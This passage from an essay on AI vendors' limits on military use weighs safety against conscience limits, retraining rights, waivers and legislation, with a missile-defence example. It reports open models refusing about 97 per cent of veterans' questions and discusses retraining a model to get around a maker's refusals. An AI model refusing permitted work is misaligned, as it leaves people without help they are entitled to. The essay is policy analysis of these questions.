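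The difficulty of removing refusals still matters to an official who orders a vendor to drop its safeguards. Unlike deleting a contract clause, removing a trained refusal changes the product itself. The new model might answer every question about missiles but be worse at telling a warhead from a decoy, so the department would have to test it again. That is a reason to allow time and money for the change, but it doesn't show that the maker should be able to forbid it.

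3. The maker keeps changing the product after delivery.

As Trope observes, an aircraft or drone usually keeps the same basic abilities throughout its service life. But a model may become less accurate as conditions change, and its maker may soon replace it. The missile defence might pass its trials in March with one version of the model and face an attack in June with another, and only the maker would know in detail what had changed.

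The department drew the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In its case against Anthropic, it argued that a firm could use a new version to interfere with military work. Both concerns are reasonable and can be addressed together. The maker should report and test its changes, and the department should decide when to install them. Neither duty requires the maker to approve the use of the model during an attack.

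4. The law lags behind new abilities.

Amodei made this argument about surveillance, and Thompson partly agrees. He writes that many supposed safeguards against surveillance really came from "friction", the labour and expense of watching people, which AI removes. But he wants new laws and stronger oversight to replace those safeguards, not an executive's judgement. Schneier and Sanders, who are much less friendly to the Pentagon, reach the same conclusion.

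In *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Scott Rutter, a retired army officer, accuses Amodei of inconsistency for asking the government to act on job losses from AI but relying on private contract terms on war. This is a little unfair, because Anthropic says its leaders have supported state and federal legislation on AI safety.

A contract could fill the gap until Congress acts. Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome one as protection against a less scrupulous successor. It would be weak protection, since OpenAI reached its own deal within hours of Hegseth's move against Anthropic. Missile defence is weak evidence that such a gap exists, because a base's right to defend itself is as clear with AI as it was before.

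5. A firm may choose what it sells.

Schneier and Sanders accept that the Pentagon needs lethal products, and that tanks and hand grenades don't come with ethical guard rails. They also think a company may decline to meet the Pentagon's requirements, and the Pentagon may then buy elsewhere. They regard the dispute as ordinary procurement, apart from the government's threats.

A software firm is free to decline a contract, but so is a grenade maker, so that freedom can't justify a special rule for AI. The practical difference is that a firm that runs live filters, as OpenAI does, can keep enforcing its limits after delivery, while a grenade maker can't. The freedom to decline a missile-defence contract does not include a right to block the system once an attack has begun.

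### Safety and conscience

Some of these premises support limits based on safety, and others support limits based on conscience. One way to tell the two kinds of limit apart is to ask whether the maker would drop the limit if its model worked perfectly. A maximum takeoff weight is a safety limit because an aircraft that could lift anything would not need one. A pacifist engineer's objection to a bomb is based on conscience, and it would be stronger if the bomb never missed.

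Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons is only partly a safety limit. Amodei's public argument for it in February was mainly about reliability, but he had given another reason a month earlier. In an essay quoted by Trope, he worried that these weapons are powerful and subject to little accountability, and that a democratic government might turn them "against their own people to seize power". Making the weapons more accurate would increase that danger.

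Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance is mainly a matter of conscience. Amodei called such surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The company's secondary reason, the risk of accidental over-collection, is about safety.

So both exclusions rest on safety and conscience, with safety more prominent in the first and conscience in the second. Even the safety argument is partly moral. Amodei said Anthropic would not "knowingly provide" a product that puts soldiers and civilians at risk, which combines a technical judgement about the risk with a moral refusal to take part in it.

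The distinction matters because evidence can settle a dispute about safety. If trials show that the model can sort 60 objects accurately, the safety objection to using it at the base disappears. Amodei's fear of a seizure of power hardly applies there either, since interceptors built to hit warheads would be little use for controlling a population. Neither of his reasons, then, requires a ban on this use, which may be why Anthropic was willing to discuss exceptions. Rutter goes further, writing that the company agreed in December 2025 to let the military use its models for missile and cyber defence.

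### What the department wanted to change for itself

In August 2025, five months before Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause, the department published a 15-page guide to acquiring rights in AI systems, including a section on "Unique AI Program Objectives". Trope counted nine references in the guide to retraining, which means training an existing model further on new data. He notes that the department rarely needs a comparable right when it buys ordinary equipment.

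According to the guide, the data inside a model matter because they determine whether somebody can maintain and retrain it and "modify the model's behavior". The guide says officials who plan to retrain a model should work out how to secure rights to its training data and weights. It also lists possible aims for a system, such as expanding it to broader missions and transferring it to other platforms, and warns that buying AI as a service may add complexity.

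Trope thinks the department could get around a contractor's limits by buying a model for aerial reconnaissance and later having it retrained to choose targets for an armed drone. The guide leaves open whether the developer, the department or a rival firm would do the retraining. Trope thinks the two sides need to settle this issue before they negotiate anything else.

The guide is good evidence that the department thought AI models differed from its usual purchases, but it doesn't support the conclusion that makers should therefore have more control. The department responded to software that can change by seeking the power to change it. But the guide treats this power as something officials must negotiate for, not something a buyer gets automatically. It advises them to explain to vendors "not only what the Government wants, but why", and to describe the intended uses.

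Retraining also weakens the maker's claim to set safety conditions. If the Army retrains the missile-defence model on its own secret radar data, the maker's test results no longer apply to the model the Army is using. The maker could reasonably refuse to vouch for it, but would have little basis for telling the Army how far to trust it.

### Middle courses

AI models could be treated as courts treated the helicopter hatch, with the maker warning of faults but having no veto over use. The maker would tell the department that, for example, its model mistakes one type of decoy for a warhead, and an official would decide whether to use it anyway. During an attack, the officer would not need anyone's permission. This approach gives the department the benefit of the maker's greater knowledge of the model, but the maker can warn only about faults it has found, and there may be many it hasn't. The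 government contractor defence might also be hard to use, because nobody writes a precise specification for everything a general model does. Warnings also don't help a firm that objects to the mission itself.

A stricter version would set tested limits that an official may waive. Suppose trials show that the model mistakes one warhead in 500 for a decoy when it faces up to 40 objects, but one in 40 when it faces 60. The contract would set the limit at 40 objects. If an attack then involved 60 objects, 12 of them warheads, the official would plainly be right to waive the limit. All 12 warheads would get through if the system stayed off, whereas if it ran, the model would overlook 0.3 warheads on average, or about one in every three such attacks.

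Now suppose the model also mistakes one airliner in 40 for a missile. At a remote desert base this hardly matters. Near a busy airport with 20 airliners in range, there is a roughly 40 per cent chance that the model will target at least one of them. An official might well refuse the waiver there. The right decision depends on the error rates, which the maker can help measure, and on facts about the place, which the department has and the maker lacks.

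Nobody could obtain a waiver in 50 seconds, so an official would have to grant it in advance for a whole class of attacks. Each new version of the model would also need new trials, which would be hard to reconcile with Hegseth's wish to have models in service within 30 days of release. Despite these drawbacks, this approach is the best compromise for limits based on safety, because it makes the maker state its concern in a form engineers can check and leaves the decision to an official who answers to elected leaders.

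Under another proposal, the government would hold the model's weights, run the model on its own computers and retrain it as it liked. No company could then interrupt the missile defence or learn about the operation. The military already has part of this benefit, since Anthropic says it can neither monitor nor disable Claude on classified systems. But developers regard their models as their most valuable secrets, so they might refuse to hand over the weights or charge a great deal for them. The government's copy would also fall behind the newest models unless the developer kept sending new ones.

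The department could instead use open-weight models, which anybody can download. Schneier on Security reports that it has already deployed dozens of them. In many cases the department would no longer be bound by the maker's terms, but the models would still behave as the maker trained them to. In EdgeRunner's tests, OpenAI's two open models refused about 97 per cent of the veterans' questions. The public model that answered the most, DeepSeek R1, comes from a Chinese company, which raises separate security concerns.

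A statute is the better way to set limits based on conscience. Thompson, Schneier and Rosen disagree about much else, but all want public rules to set the limits that companies have been trying to set through contracts. Congress could ban the bulk analysis of purchased location records, and the ban would apply whichever model the department used. It could also require that a person switch on an automatic missile defence and be able to stop it, while letting the system choose its targets during the 50 seconds.

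Rutter proposes a standing panel to work out such rules, with members from the AI industry, the armed forces, Congress, civil liberties groups and allied countries. It would set the minimum human control over lethal force and the conditions for domestic surveillance, and require audits before any AI system goes into combat. Most of its members would be unelected, as Amodei is, so the panel could meet Thompson's objection only if Congress voted on its standards. Rutter does want the standards written into statutes and treaties.

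Legislation is slow, however. Rosen says that even updating an internal directive takes too long to keep pace with the technology, and Congress usually takes longer. A detailed statute could also become outdated. If Congress had banned automatic target selection because the models of 2026 were unreliable, the ban might still be in force when a much better model could save the base. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying the forbidden purposes itself and letting officials set the acceptable error rates, which they can change after new tests.
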